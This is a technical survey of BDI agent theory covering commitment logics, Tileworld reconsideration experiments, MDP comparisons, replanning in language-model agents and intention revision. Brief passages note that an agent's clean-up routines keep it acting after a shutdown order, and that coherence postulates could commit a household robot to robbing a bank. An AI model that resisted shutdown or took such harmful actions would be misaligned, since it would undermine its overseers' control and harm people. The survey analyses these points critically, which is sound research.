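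Cohen and Levesque's Dudley saves Nell because he may not drop a persistent goal until he believes that it is already true or never will be. Believing that it will become true later is not enough. Under the same rule, Alex goes to the store for beer he doesn't need. A designer could avoid this by using the relativised form and making Alex's reason "there will be no beer unless I buy some", but McDermott didn't know how to handle that kind of conditional.

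Rao and Georgeff say that the problem doesn't arise in their logic. Their agent can work out that it will reach its goal if it does only what it intends and its beliefs hold, and that it may fail otherwise. It therefore has no grounds to think the goal will come about without its effort. Their axioms also require only a belief that success is possible, so Dudley never has to believe that Nell *will* be rescued. The drawback is that the logic doesn't give the traveler to London the confidence she needs to plan her evenings.

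Thomason considers three ways of stating McDermott's conditional. The first is to drop an intention if the goal would come about even if the agent did nothing. But doing nothing may not be an option. If Dudley doesn't rescue Nell, he will cook breakfast, so that is the alternative to compare with the rescue. The second is to drop an intention if the goal would come about without this particular plan. This fails when two routes to the tracks are equally good. If Dudley weren't taking the first route, he would take the second and still save Nell, so he would wrongly drop his plan to take the first. Thomason settles on the third, in which the agent drops an intention if it believes that the goal would come about even if it acted on no plan to achieve it. Under this rule, Alex can stay home but Dudley has to go.

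Thomason thinks a program could apply this rule without much extra work. Before the news about Nell, Dudley planned to make breakfast, eat it, wash the dishes and read a novel. To find out whether the rescue is necessary, he only has to ask what would happen to Nell if he followed that plan. Alternatively, a program could store the reason for each of its beliefs about the future. If "Nell will be safe" depends on "I will untie her", the program can't use that belief as a reason to stay home. The second method seems to suit a BDI agent that already keeps explicit records better, though most of the languages described so far don't store reasons for beliefs.

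### Commitments that other agents rely on

Thomason's rule gives no clear answer when two agents depend on each other. Dudley promises Dick Daring that he will save Nell if Dick doesn't, and Dick promises Dudley the same. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes, but if each works out that the other will therefore stay home, both go. Another round of reasoning leaves them both at home again. Thomason assumes they can't talk after making their promises.

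Levesque and colleagues give an example in which one driver leads another home until the second driver knows the way. Suppose that each has an ordinary persistent goal. If the leader realizes that he doesn't know where the second driver lives, he may drop the goal and speed off without explanation. Because either driver could leave this way, the leader may also misread what the second driver does. If the second driver pulls over with car trouble, the leader may conclude that the second driver has recognized the road, and drive on.

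They therefore change what happens when one member of a team privately learns that the joint goal is impossible or already achieved. That member may stop working toward the goal, but becomes committed to telling the others. Each driver can then assume that the other is still taking part until he hears otherwise. The theory assumes that the agents can always reach each other, so it wouldn't help Dudley and Dick. It does suggest that if a landing scheduler drops a landing time after a pilot has slowed down to meet it, the scheduler should treat the change as incomplete until the pilot knows. According to Creel, researchers have built industrial robotics software and a program for teams of agents on this theory of joint intention.

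### Agents that believe every logical truth

All of these logics describe beliefs, goals and intentions as what is true throughout a set of possible worlds. Logical truths hold in every world, so the agent believes all of them, however complicated, along with everything that follows from its other beliefs. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the agent also has every logical truth as a goal and an intention so, for example, it intends that the parcel either be in room 12 or not be there.

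That intention can never end, which contradicts the axiom that no intention lasts forever. Rao and Georgeff mention that they could restrict the axiom to intentions about actions, to allow for goals such as keeping a room warm. This restriction would also remove the contradiction.

Logical omniscience also limits their solution to the problem of side effects. The woman can intend the filling without the pain because the link between them is a fact about dentistry. But if something follows by logic alone from what an agent intends, the agent intends that too. A runner who intends to finish ahead of all her rivals also intends that each of them finish behind her, even a friend she would like to see win. Rao and Georgeff say that a different semantics could partly solve the problem. It would mean giving up the rules that agents believe and intend every logical truth and whatever follows from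 their other beliefs and intentions.

In their logics, Rao and Georgeff also leave out how an agent forms an intention through deliberation and how it modifies one when circumstances change. They present their three strategies as examples and don't suggest that these are enough to describe realistic agents.

Creel notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designing agents, not as a logic for agents to reason with. A designer who uses any of these theories that way still has to account for the work of checking the conditions. In the logic, a single-minded agent sees at once everything its beliefs imply, so it gives up as soon as they imply that success is impossible. A real robot may have to search every remaining route to find out whether it can still reach room 12, and it can't deliver the parcel while searching.

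## How often an agent should reconsider

The delivery robot has to check its route often enough to find out that the ramp has closed, but every check takes time away from the delivery. The commitment axioms cover only what justifies dropping an intention, not how often to check. Researchers have mostly studied the question in simulations, where they can control how long planning takes and how fast the world changes.

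### Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation that many later researchers adapted. Tileworld is a square grid containing an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent moves one square at a time and earns points by pushing tiles into a hole until it has filled every square of the hole. Holes differ in size and point value, and new ones appear while the agent is working. Pollack and Ringuette meant the simulation as an abstract version of a robot's task of carrying messages to people around an office.

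Their agent follows the IRMA design. In the simplest version, it deliberates by choosing the hole with the highest score. A more sophisticated version estimates each hole's *likely value*, which Cariani writes as

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / [dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × dist(*h*, *tᵢ*)]

Here *a* is the agent, *h* is the hole, and the *tᵢ* are the tiles needed to fill it, one for each square. The factor of two roughly accounts for walking from the hole to a tile and pushing the tile back. Likely value therefore estimates points per step.

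Suppose a 6-point hole is four steps away and needs two tiles, one and two steps from the hole. Its likely value is 6 / (4 + 2 + 4), or 0.6. A 10-point hole is twelve steps away and needs three tiles, each three steps from the hole, so its likely value is 10 / (12 + 18), or about 0.33. An agent that ranks holes by likely value chooses the 6-point hole, even though it would choose the 10-point hole if it compared only scores.

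The filter override compares only scores, and *v* is the margin by which a new hole's score has to beat the current target's before the agent will consider it. With *v* set to 3, an agent on its way to the 6-point hole would stop to consider the 10-point hole and then reject it. With *v* set to 5, it would keep walking without considering the new hole. The experimenter can also make *v* negative, and at minus infinity the agent deliberates about every hole that appears.

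### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler world without tiles, where an agent scores just by reaching a hole. The agent always knows where every hole is and plans a route to one hole at a time. They varied how fast the world changed and measured each agent's *effectiveness*, which is its score divided by the highest possible score.

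Kinny and Georgeff compared three agents: a cautious one that replanned after every step, a bold one that finished its whole plan first, and one that replanned after every four steps. Cariani would rather call the bold agent "stubborn", since changing a plan can take boldness. Bold agents did better when planning was slow, but cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

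An example shows why planning time matters so much. Suppose a hole is twelve steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units. The agent that replans every four steps makes three plans and arrives after 18. The cautious agent makes twelve plans and arrives after 36, by which time the hole may have vanished. If making a plan takes only a tenth of a unit, the bold agent arrives after 12.1 units and the cautious one after 13.2. The cautious agent then loses little time, and it can switch to a better hole at any step.

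The usual summary of these experiments is that bold agents do best in a slowly changing world and cautious ones do best in a very fast one. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), found this pattern on a 20-by-20 grid when planning took no time. The bold agent did better until the world's clock ticked about 28 times per agent step, and the cautious agent did better at higher speeds. Holes lasted 240 to 960 ticks, or about 9 to 34 agent steps at the crossover speed. At the highest speed tested, they lasted 3 to 12 steps, so many holes would vanish before an agent could cross the grid.

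Another experiment by Kinny and Georgeff complicates this summary. When the agents replanned every time their target vanished, as well as on their usual schedule, the bold agent performed best at every rate of change.

A bold agent without this trigger keeps walking to a hole that no longer exists. If the hole vanishes after three of the twelve steps, the agent wastes the other nine, and this happens more often as the world changes faster. A cautious agent avoids the waste, but only by making a new plan at every step, most of which just continue the old one. With the trigger, the bold agent got the main benefit of frequent replanning without having to replan at every step. In terms of the commitment axioms, the trigger moved the agent from nearly blind commitment toward single-minded commitment.

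An agent in a fast-changing world needs to notice quickly when a change ruins its plan. Replanning on a schedule is an inefficient way to do this, so rapid change alone doesn't justify frequent replanning. The bold agents in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment never replanned in the middle of a plan, so the crossover in that experiment is consistent with Kinny and Georgeff's result.

The result depends on two simplifications. The agent can see without extra work that its target has gone, and the designer knows in advance to watch for this. A delivery robot can't see from the ramp that the recipient has left the building. It has to call the room, so it needs a rule for how often to call.

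Cariani similarly expects policies that respond to relevant changes in the agent or its surroundings to do strictly better than policies that respond only to the passage of time. For example, an agent heading for a valuable hole has no reason to stop and reconsider just because it has taken another four steps.

### Reconsideration as a choice about whether to think

In the experiments with bold and cautious agents, the designer decided in advance how often the agent would reconsider. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to decide this itself while running. They adapted a theory from Russell and Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats thinking as one more action the agent can choose.

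At each moment the agent has a default action, which for a BDI agent is the next step of its plan. It can take that step, or it can deliberate first in the hope of finding something better. In simplified notation, the value of deliberating is

V(deliberate) = U(action found by deliberating) − U(default action) − time cost

The agent deliberates if this value is positive, and otherwise takes the default action.

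Suppose the delivery robot estimates a 20% chance that deliberating would turn up a route worth 15 units more than its current one. The expected gain is 3 units, so the robot should stop to deliberate if that would take time worth 2 units, but keep driving if it would take time worth 4.

The robot doesn't know what deliberation will turn up, so it has to estimate the gain, for example from how past deliberation has gone. It could also spend a long time working out which computations are worth doing. Russell and Wefald therefore assume that the agent considers only single steps of computation and values each one as if it would act immediately afterward. Such an agent may never start a calculation that becomes useful only at its third step. Schut and Wooldridge simplify further by treating deliberation as a single action, so the agent has to estimate only one value.

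For Tileworld, they turn this into a short rule. The agent keeps going if

distance to target < average distance / new holes

and otherwise deliberates. The average distance runs from the agent's position to every square on the grid. The number of new holes is an estimate of how many have appeared since the agent last deliberated, based on how fast the world changes. The agent doesn't use the positions of the new holes, because looking for the closest one is part of deliberation.

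If the average distance is 10 and the target is 6 steps away, the agent keeps walking when it expects one new hole, since 6 is less than 10. When it expects two, the threshold falls to 5 and the agent deliberates. An agent close to its target will rarely stop to deliberate, even if many holes have appeared.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with bold and cautious ones in 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. As planning became slower, its lead over the bold agent shrank, and when each plan took four time steps the two were about equally effective. The cautious agent's effectiveness fell the most because it planned before every step. Schut and Wooldridge still prefer the adaptive agent when planning is slow because it reached a similar score with far fewer moves. That is an advantage if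 movement uses fuel, but not if only the score matters.

The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear and vanish during a long planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. This conflicts with the earlier finding that bold agents do better when planning is slow. A likely reason is that the Tileworld rule leaves out the time deliberation takes, although the general theory subtracts it. Slower planning raises the estimated number of new holes, which makes the agent more likely to deliberate, and nothing in the rule offsets this.

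The rule's estimate of distance is also rough. On a 20-by-20 grid where the agent can move diagonally, the average distance from the center to a random square is about 6.7 steps. If four holes have appeared at random, the nearest will be about 4 steps away on average, but the rule divides 6.7 by 4 and gets 1.7. An agent three steps from its target would therefore stop to deliberate, although the nearest new hole is probably farther away than its target.

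Cariani, discussing a later version of this work by Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, doubts that either side of the comparison accurately estimates what it is meant to. The rule ignores how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. It also makes agents more likely to stick to their plans near the edge of the grid, where the average distance is larger. The features that matter may also change with the task.

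Cariani's main objection is that he doesn't see what makes the rule metareasoning. In a weak sense, any decision about whether to think counts, but then the word adds little. In a stronger sense, metareasoning requires a dedicated part of the agent that monitors the agent's thinking, and this agent only compares two distances. Marc van Zee and Thomas Icard also treat reconsideration as metareasoning, and Cariani's question applies to the whole approach.

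The theory helps designers improve the rule, which matters more to them than the label. It shows that the rule lacks a term for planning time. Someone who knew only that the rule seemed to work would have no particular reason to expect such a term. The theory also shows what information the agent needs, and getting that information is the main practical difficulty. Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent the true rates at which holes appear and assumed that those rates never change, but a robot in a real building would have to learn such rates.

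### Working out every choice in advance

An agent that already knew the best action for every situation would never have to decide whether to reconsider. Designers can in principle compute such a policy by describing the whole task as a *Markov decision process*. The description consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, the reward R(*s*, *a*) for each action, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is then

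V(*s*) = max over *a* of [R(*s*, *a*) + β Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) V(*s′*)]

Value iteration, a standard method, starts with a guess for the value of every state and applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle. The policy is to take whichever action gives the maximum. If the probabilities and rewards are right, no other policy earns more on average. The policy also covers every state, so the agent can look up what to do next even if a gust of wind or a failed action puts it somewhere unexpected. A BDI agent, by contrast, may choose a poor target, and it may have to plan again if something knocks it off its route.

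The difficulty is the number of states. In Kinny and Georgeff's version of Tileworld, an *n*-by-*n* grid has *n*² possible positions for the agent, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, which gives *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states in all. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, list the totals for small grids:

| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
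| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 × 6 | About 2.5 trillion |
| 7 × 7 | About 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | About 10³² |

They put the limit for an exact solution at a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid. By the same formula, the 20-by-20 grid has about 10¹²³ states. A BDI agent does no work before the game starts, and its planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the grid.

Simari and Parsons simplified the Markov decision process to compare the two designs on larger grids. In one approach, the policy used only the one, two or three closest holes. In another, they combined four solved 4-by-4 grids into a 7-by-7 window that moved with the agent. They ran each policy 20 times at each rate of change, alongside Schut's adaptive BDI agent.

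On a 7-by-7 grid, the policy based on the three closest holes did best, beating the BDI agent even when the BDI agent's planning took no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent never did worse than the policies, and it did much better when the world changed slowly. The agent using the moving window could see only three squares in any direction, while the BDI agent could consider every hole on the grid. At the highest rates of change, the designs performed about equally because most holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

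Simari and Parsons describe their simplifications as crude and their conclusions as tentative. Their large-grid result shows that a simple BDI agent can beat a badly approximated policy. For a problem of this size, researchers would now usually have a neural network learn a policy from millions of games, and the result doesn't show how the BDI agent would compare with a policy learned that way.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, explain that the BDI agent loses points because it chooses what to achieve before working out how. To choose the best target, it would need to know how much effort each one would take to reach and how likely the attempt is to succeed, but means-end reasoning supplies that information only after deliberation has finished. Simari and Parsons prove that if both steps were optimal, the agent's plans would match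 the optimal policy. In practice, a designer who had the optimal policy could run it directly, and the agent would not need intentions.

The opposite conversion, from a plan to a policy, may be more useful. Suppose a BDI agent has a plan that leads through three states to its goal. The designer can give those states rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, then run value iteration to fill in values for the surrounding states. After a few rounds, an agent that strays from the path returns to it by the shortest route, and with more computation it finds better ways to reach the goal. The designer can stop at any time, so the agent has a usable policy early on, even in a problem too large to solve from scratch.

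All of this assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world. If it can't, the designer can use a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent tracks how likely each state is and the policy assigns an action to each set of probabilities. For example, the agent may drive to the ramp if it is 60% sure the ramp is open, but call ahead first if it is only 30% sure. The policy therefore includes the right amount of checking, which a BDI agent has to get from a separate rule. But even two possible states allow infinitely many sets of probabilities, so exact solutions are even harder to compute. Simari and Parsons show that their match between optimal plans and optimal policies carries over to this case, although that doesn't make either easier to find. Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons used a partially observable process only to decide when a BDI agent should reconsider.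 Cariani thinks that version faces much the same objections as the distance rule.

Intentions save no computation if looking up the best action, or recomputing it, is as quick as checking whether the current plan is still valid. This is true of small, stable tasks with known probabilities, but not of larger ones. It also isn't true when rewards keep changing, because a precomputed policy is optimal only for the rewards the designer specified. If someone in room 12 cancels their parcel and the policy has no state for a cancelled parcel, the designer has to compute a new policy.

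### How often language-model agents should replan

Language-model agents face the same choice, since writing a plan takes time and money. Many of them follow a method called ReAct, in which the model reasons before every action. *Learning When to Plan* tested whether so much planning helps. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 language model, play two games 100 times each. In one, the model searched for a target in a network while seeing only part of it at a time. The other was Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player must gather materials, make tools and survive. Some agents never planned, while others wrote a new plan every step, every two steps, every four, and so on.

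In both games, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best. Those that planned at every step used the most computation and did worse. Follow-up tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a set of text adventures gave curves of different shapes, but an intermediate interval was again best.

The Tileworld experiments can't fully explain this result. A cautious Tileworld agent does badly because the world changes while it plans, but these games pause while the model thinks, so the harm must come from the new plans themselves. In the network search, the agents that planned at every step backtracked the most, which suggests that they kept changing direction. A Tileworld agent's plans are always correct, so replanning can hurt it only by taking time. A language model's new plan may be worse than the one it replaces, and even an agent that alternates between two good plans completes neither.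 This resembles the case of Sartre's young man, who kept changing his mind, more than the argument from limited time.

*Learning When to Plan* includes this damage in its account of what planning costs. The cost grows with how often the agent plans and shrinks as its plans get better:

C(noise) = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant. A perfect planner could replan at any frequency without this kind of harm. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and nobody fitted it to the data.

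Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for its score in Crafter and penalize it for the length of its plans. The trained model scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained larger model's 0.379, and produced 85% fewer tokens.

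That comparison mixes the benefit of better timing with the benefit of practice at the game. In a fairer comparison, the planning model clearly beat a small model that went through the same two training stages without any plans. With reinforcement learning alone, and no imitation stage, a model that could plan did worse than one that couldn't. The main experiments don't include a trained agent that plans on a fixed schedule, so they don't show whether the learned timing is better than a well-chosen interval. When the researchers increased the penalty for planning, the model planned less and its score fell only a little. The model may have come to act more like a precomputed policy, with the results of past planning stored in its weights.

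Replanning at every step worked better in other experiments. *PilotRL* (2025) tested a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B on BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid world. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the success rate by 14.96%. The agent also took longer routes when it updated less often, averaging 24.5 steps with updates every five steps, 18.2 with updates every two, and fewer with updates at every step. However, the method updates the plan at every step, so the slower schedules tested the model under conditions its designers hadn't intended.

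*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) found an even larger effect in a controller that pushes a block into position. The controller plans with a learned model of how the block will move, not a language model. Across ten trained models, it succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and on 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. Replanning at every step also beat replanning every four steps for all ten models, although it required 3.8 times as many plans. Frequent replanning may help because small errors in the predicted motion add up, so that after a few pushes the block is no longer where the controller predicted.

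These results are consistent if the best replanning interval depends on how quickly plans go out of date and how reliable new ones are. A controller replanning toward a fixed target position keeps the same goal, so each new plan mostly corrects errors. A language model playing Crafter can choose among many goals, and a new plan may switch it to a different one. Neither *Learning When to Plan* nor *PilotRL* varied how fast the environment changed in these comparisons, so they can't show whether language-model agents should reconsider more often when it changes faster.

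*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) suggests that when an agent replans matters as well as how often. Web agents made a plan, explored the site, and then planned again. Among plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that perfectly matched a human's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. But the agents completed substantially more of their subgoals with the new plans, because they had seen what the site allowed them to do. Replanning before exploring would not have given them this information.

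The clearest parallel with Kinny and Georgeff's last experiment comes from work on cooperation. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a language-model agent works with a partner and keeps an estimate of what the partner is trying to do. It carries on with its current task until the partner's behavior contradicts that estimate. The paper compares this trigger with three others that use the same planner and the same information. In one setting, the results were:

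| What makes the agent replan | Replans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's behavior contradicts the estimate | 2.0 | 1,533 |
| Ten steps have passed | 43 | 1,490 |
| A task is complete or a held item changes | 169 | 1,510 |
| A separate language model decides it is time | 119 | 1,480 |

The agent earned about as much reward with two new plans as the others did with dozens, so the main gain is less replanning. Like the bold Tileworld agent that noticed when its target vanished, it could stick to its plan because it was watching for the right event. Here, however, nobody could list that event beforehand, so the agent needed an up-to-date model of its partner to recognize a surprise. Using a separate language model to decide when to replan was a poor substitute, since it called for 119 new plans and presumably added a good deal of computation.

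The four triggers would look almost interchangeable if researchers had reported only the reward. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, recommends also measuring reaction delay, wasted actions, how often someone has to intervene, and the cost of running the model. It leaves open how long an agent should act before observing and replanning.

An agent can also need fewer new plans if it commits to less in each one. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes two ways to plan when some facts are missing. A conservative agent relies only on what it has observed, so it might plan as far as the door of an unexplored room and extend the plan once it gets there. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when an action fails. If its guesses are right, it may need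 only one plan. The conservative agent has to plan more often, but it is usually extending a plan that worked, which is how Bratman expected people to treat partial plans.

Planning with a language model gets slower as the agent works. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that each request for a new plan usually includes recent observations, past failures and messages from other agents, so the text the model has to read grows over an episode. Kinny and Georgeff's results imply that such an agent should become bolder as planning slows. The 2026 paper's system decides at each possible replanning point whether to call the planner, and it limits how much text the planner can read and how long it can take. It can also shorten the text first, which keeps planning fast enough for the agent to stay cautious.

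## What happens when a plan fails or a belief changes

Suppose the delivery robot reconsiders its plan to take a parcel to room 12 and abandons the trip. It still has the parcel on board, and it may also have agreed to collect outgoing mail on the same floor afterwards because it expected to be there anyway. If it deletes only the delivery, it will keep carrying a parcel it no longer intends to deliver, and it will still be committed to a mail collection it may not be able to make.

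*Intention revision* means changing an agent's intentions so that they are again consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. This section covers what else has to change once an intention is dropped or its plan fails. Deciding when to reconsider is a separate problem.

### When a plan fails

A plan fails when the agent can't carry out the next step. Most BDI systems then try another applicable plan for the same goal. If there isn't one, the goal fails, and so does the plan that contained it, so the agent looks for another plan for the higher-level goal. If the top-level goal fails, the agent drops the whole intention. For example, a delivery robot that finds the lift broken would try the ramp. If the ramp is closed too, it might leave the parcel at the front desk, and if nobody is at the desk, it would give up the delivery.

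Sardina and Padgham point out in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* that AgentSpeak, in its original form, allows an agent to drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step, even if the obstacle is temporary or there is another way to reach the goal. For example, an agent can abandon a delivery because a lift is stuck for five minutes. A single-minded agent would keep the goal as long as it believed it could still achieve it.

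The later language CAN has the opposite fault, because it can persist with a goal that was only a means to a larger one. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy soda, which has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda.

Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, makes two changes. First, the agent abandons its current plan only if it has an alternative it can start right away. Otherwise it waits, since dropping the plan would gain it nothing. Second, the agent restarts a goal only if restarting gives it something it can do. If not, the goal counts as blocked, and the agent can look for another way to achieve the higher-level goal it serves. For example, if no plan for buying soda can run, the agent buys water instead. If the shop has no water either,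 the agent waits for soda.

Sardina and Padgham prove that, leaving aside goals handed to a planner, an agent changes its approach to a higher goal only when every goal beneath that goal is stuck and has no alternative. The agent therefore keeps as much of its earlier work as it can. At the end of each cycle, it also drops any goal it believes it has achieved or whose failure condition it believes to be true. Sardina and Padgham call this strategy "flexible single-minded" and place it between single-minded and open-minded commitment.

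The repair still depends on the programmer. If the programmer leaves closing time out of the failure condition, the agent may wait for soda all night. Sardina and Padgham also assume there is good reason to expect an applicable plan to work. A robot with a slippery gripper could restart its loading plan forever, because the plan remains applicable even though it keeps failing. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent this.

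### Suspending and aborting

An agent may also have to stop working on a goal when no plan has failed, for example because someone cancels a request. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on intention revision, describes a model by Harland, Morley, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith in which every goal has a state, such as pending, active or suspended. When the agent returns to a suspended goal, it can either continue the unfinished plan, after any steps needed to resume it, or discard that plan and consider the goal afresh. If the agent suspends or drops a goal, it does the same to that goal's subgoals.

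Aborting a goal ends it permanently, but the agent first runs the *abort method* of each unfinished plan. This method is a short sequence of actions that releases whatever the plan was using or restores the surroundings.

Suppose the delivery robot is halfway up the ramp when the recipient in room 12 cancels. In this invented example, the robot reserves the ramp at the bottom and releases it at the top, so that two robots never meet on it. If the robot simply deleted its intention, it would stop on the ramp with the parcel on board, and no other robot could get past. Instead, it works outwards from the innermost plan:

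| Unfinished plan | What it would leave behind | Abort method |
|---|---|---|
| Drive up the ramp | A robot blocking a reserved ramp | Back down, then release the reservation |
| Deliver the parcel | A parcel on board that nobody expects | Return to the mailroom, unload, and record the parcel as undelivered |

The robot deletes the intention only after both methods have finished. It has to leave the ramp before releasing the reservation, or another robot might drive into it.

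A fixed abort method can fail too. If another robot is waiting at the bottom of the ramp, the first robot can't back down. Leask describes an alternative by Unruh and colleagues called *semantic compensation*, in which the agent adopts a goal to reach an acceptable state. If that goal is to be off the ramp, the robot could drive on to the top. Finding a plan for the recovery goal takes more reasoning than running a fixed sequence. In Jason, deleting a goal can trigger a clean-up plan before the agent tries an alternative.

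If the recipient had asked the robot to come back in ten minutes, the robot should have suspended the delivery. It would have had to keep the parcel but give up the ramp, then reserve the ramp again before resuming. Suspending a plan can therefore require clean-up too. An agent that cleans up also keeps acting for a while after someone tells it to stop, which matters if a person is trying to shut it down.

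Harland and colleagues leave the choice of which goals to suspend to a separate component that they don't specify. Leask also objects that their agent, like the basic control loop, doesn't check whether one intention will ruin a later step of another.

### Intentions as entries in a database

In 2009 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating an agent's beliefs and intentions as a database. A planner decides what to add, and the database makes any other changes needed to keep the beliefs and intentions consistent. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), van Zee, Doder and colleagues develop this idea by recording each intention as an action paired with a time.

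The example of Bobby, a household robot, shows why an agent needs to record the times of its planned actions. Bobby's owner tells it to buy ingredients at two o'clock and cook dinner at six. At noon the owner's partner tells Bobby to clean the house. Cleaning takes three hours, so Bobby misses the shopping and can't cook dinner. With a database of when each action had to happen and how long it took, Bobby could have detected the conflict as soon as the second order arrived.

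The database distinguishes two kinds of belief. *Strong* beliefs don't depend on what the agent intends, such as Bobby's belief that the shop closes at five. *Weak* beliefs can depend on its intentions, such as the belief that there will be food in the house by three. The weak beliefs are everything that follows from the strong beliefs together with the assumption that the agent will do what it intends:

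WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(*a*)ₜ : (*a*, *t*) ∈ I})

Here SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, and Cn means "everything that follows from". If Bobby drops the intention to shop, that action disappears from the right-hand side, and Bobby also loses the belief that there will be food, unless something else supports it.

An agent can rely on the results of its intended actions when it makes further plans. It doesn't have to believe that the preconditions of those actions will hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't. For example, it can intend to cook tonight before working out how to get the ingredients.

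The agent's beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if, as far as it believes, it could carry out all its intended actions together. Checking each action's precondition separately isn't enough. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) gives the example of an agent that has enough money for a workshop or for the conference that follows it, but not for both. In a possible future where the agent skips the workshop, it has enough money at the start of each event, so a test that checks the events separately passes both. The solution is to give the whole sequence of actions its own precondition.

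Icard, Pacuit and Shoham had published rules for revising beliefs and intentions together in 2010, though Leask notes that they didn't formally separate strong from weak beliefs. van Zee and colleagues make that separation and give five *postulates*, which are conditions that any acceptable method of revision has to meet. When a new intention *i* arrives, the old set I becomes a new set I′ such that:

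- **P1.** I′ is coherent with the agent's beliefs.
- **P2.** If *i* on its own is coherent with those beliefs, I′ contains *i*.
- **P3.** If *i* and all the old intentions are coherent together, I′ contains them all.
- **P4.** I′ contains nothing except *i* and old intentions.
- **P5.** The agent can't add back anything it left out without making I′ incoherent.

If the agent also has new information, it first revises its strong beliefs without considering its intentions. This prevents wishful thinking, such as Bobby concluding that the shop is open because it intends to shop there.

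An agent that receives several pieces of news should consider them all before it drops any of its intentions. Suppose someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and a friend invites her to a film at the time of the meal. If she considers both facts, she keeps the dentist appointment and replaces the meal with the film. If she considers only the eating restriction at first, she may cancel the appointment to save the meal, and then cancel the meal for the film.

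The postulates can also commit an agent to something its designers would never want. Suppose Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, already intends to buy food, and receives an order to buy the equipment later. If the only way to pay for both is to rob a bank in between, and Bobby believes it could do that, the two purchases are coherent. P3 then requires Bobby to keep both intentions, so it weakly believes that it will rob a bank. Its designers can prevent this by giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, or by leaving robbery out of its available actions, but they have to anticipate the problem.

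### Keeping the most valuable intentions

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, give the agent a value for each set of desires and a cost for each set of actions. The benefit of a set of intentions I is

ben(I) = v(goals(I)) − c(actions(I))

The agent's beliefs must be consistent, and so must its goals. It must believe that it can carry out each intended action, and it must not pursue anything it believes it has already achieved. Among the sets of intentions that meet these conditions, it must choose a set with the highest benefit. If several sets tie, it chooses the one that keeps the most old intentions, and if there is still a tie, the smallest one.

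The running example is a traveler in Paris who wants to be in London, not to be hungry, and to have a good meal. He plans to take a taxi to the airport, arrive early enough to eat well there, and then fly. The three desires together are worth 1,100 and the plan costs 590, so the benefit is 510. Taking the bus and eating take-out would be cheaper, but he would miss the good meal and the benefit would be only 495.

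Then bad weather makes the flight impossible. The taxi ride and the airport meal are still possible and coherent with each other, so P5, one of van Zee and colleagues' postulates, would require the traveler to keep both. He would spend 90 on a taxi and a meal worth 70 to him, a loss of 20. Under Grant and colleagues' rule, he would drop both and eat at home, which costs 20 and is worth 35.

P5 gives the worse result because an intention in van Zee and colleagues' database is only an action and a time. The database doesn't record that the taxi was mainly for the flight, so the planner itself would have to detect this and withdraw the taxi. In AgentSpeak, the taxi would normally be a step in the plan for getting to London, and the agent would drop it along with that plan. However, P5 doesn't require designers to assign a number to everything the agent might want or do.

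Grant and colleagues' rule makes commitments fragile because an agent would replace all its intentions to gain one unit of benefit. The number of intentions it keeps matters only when options tie on benefit. Grant and colleagues favor small changes partly because they make an agent easier for others to predict, but their model leaves out other agents. If the traveler had arranged to meet a friend at the airport restaurant, he would leave the friend waiting whenever another plan had a higher benefit, unless he had already counted the value of the meeting.

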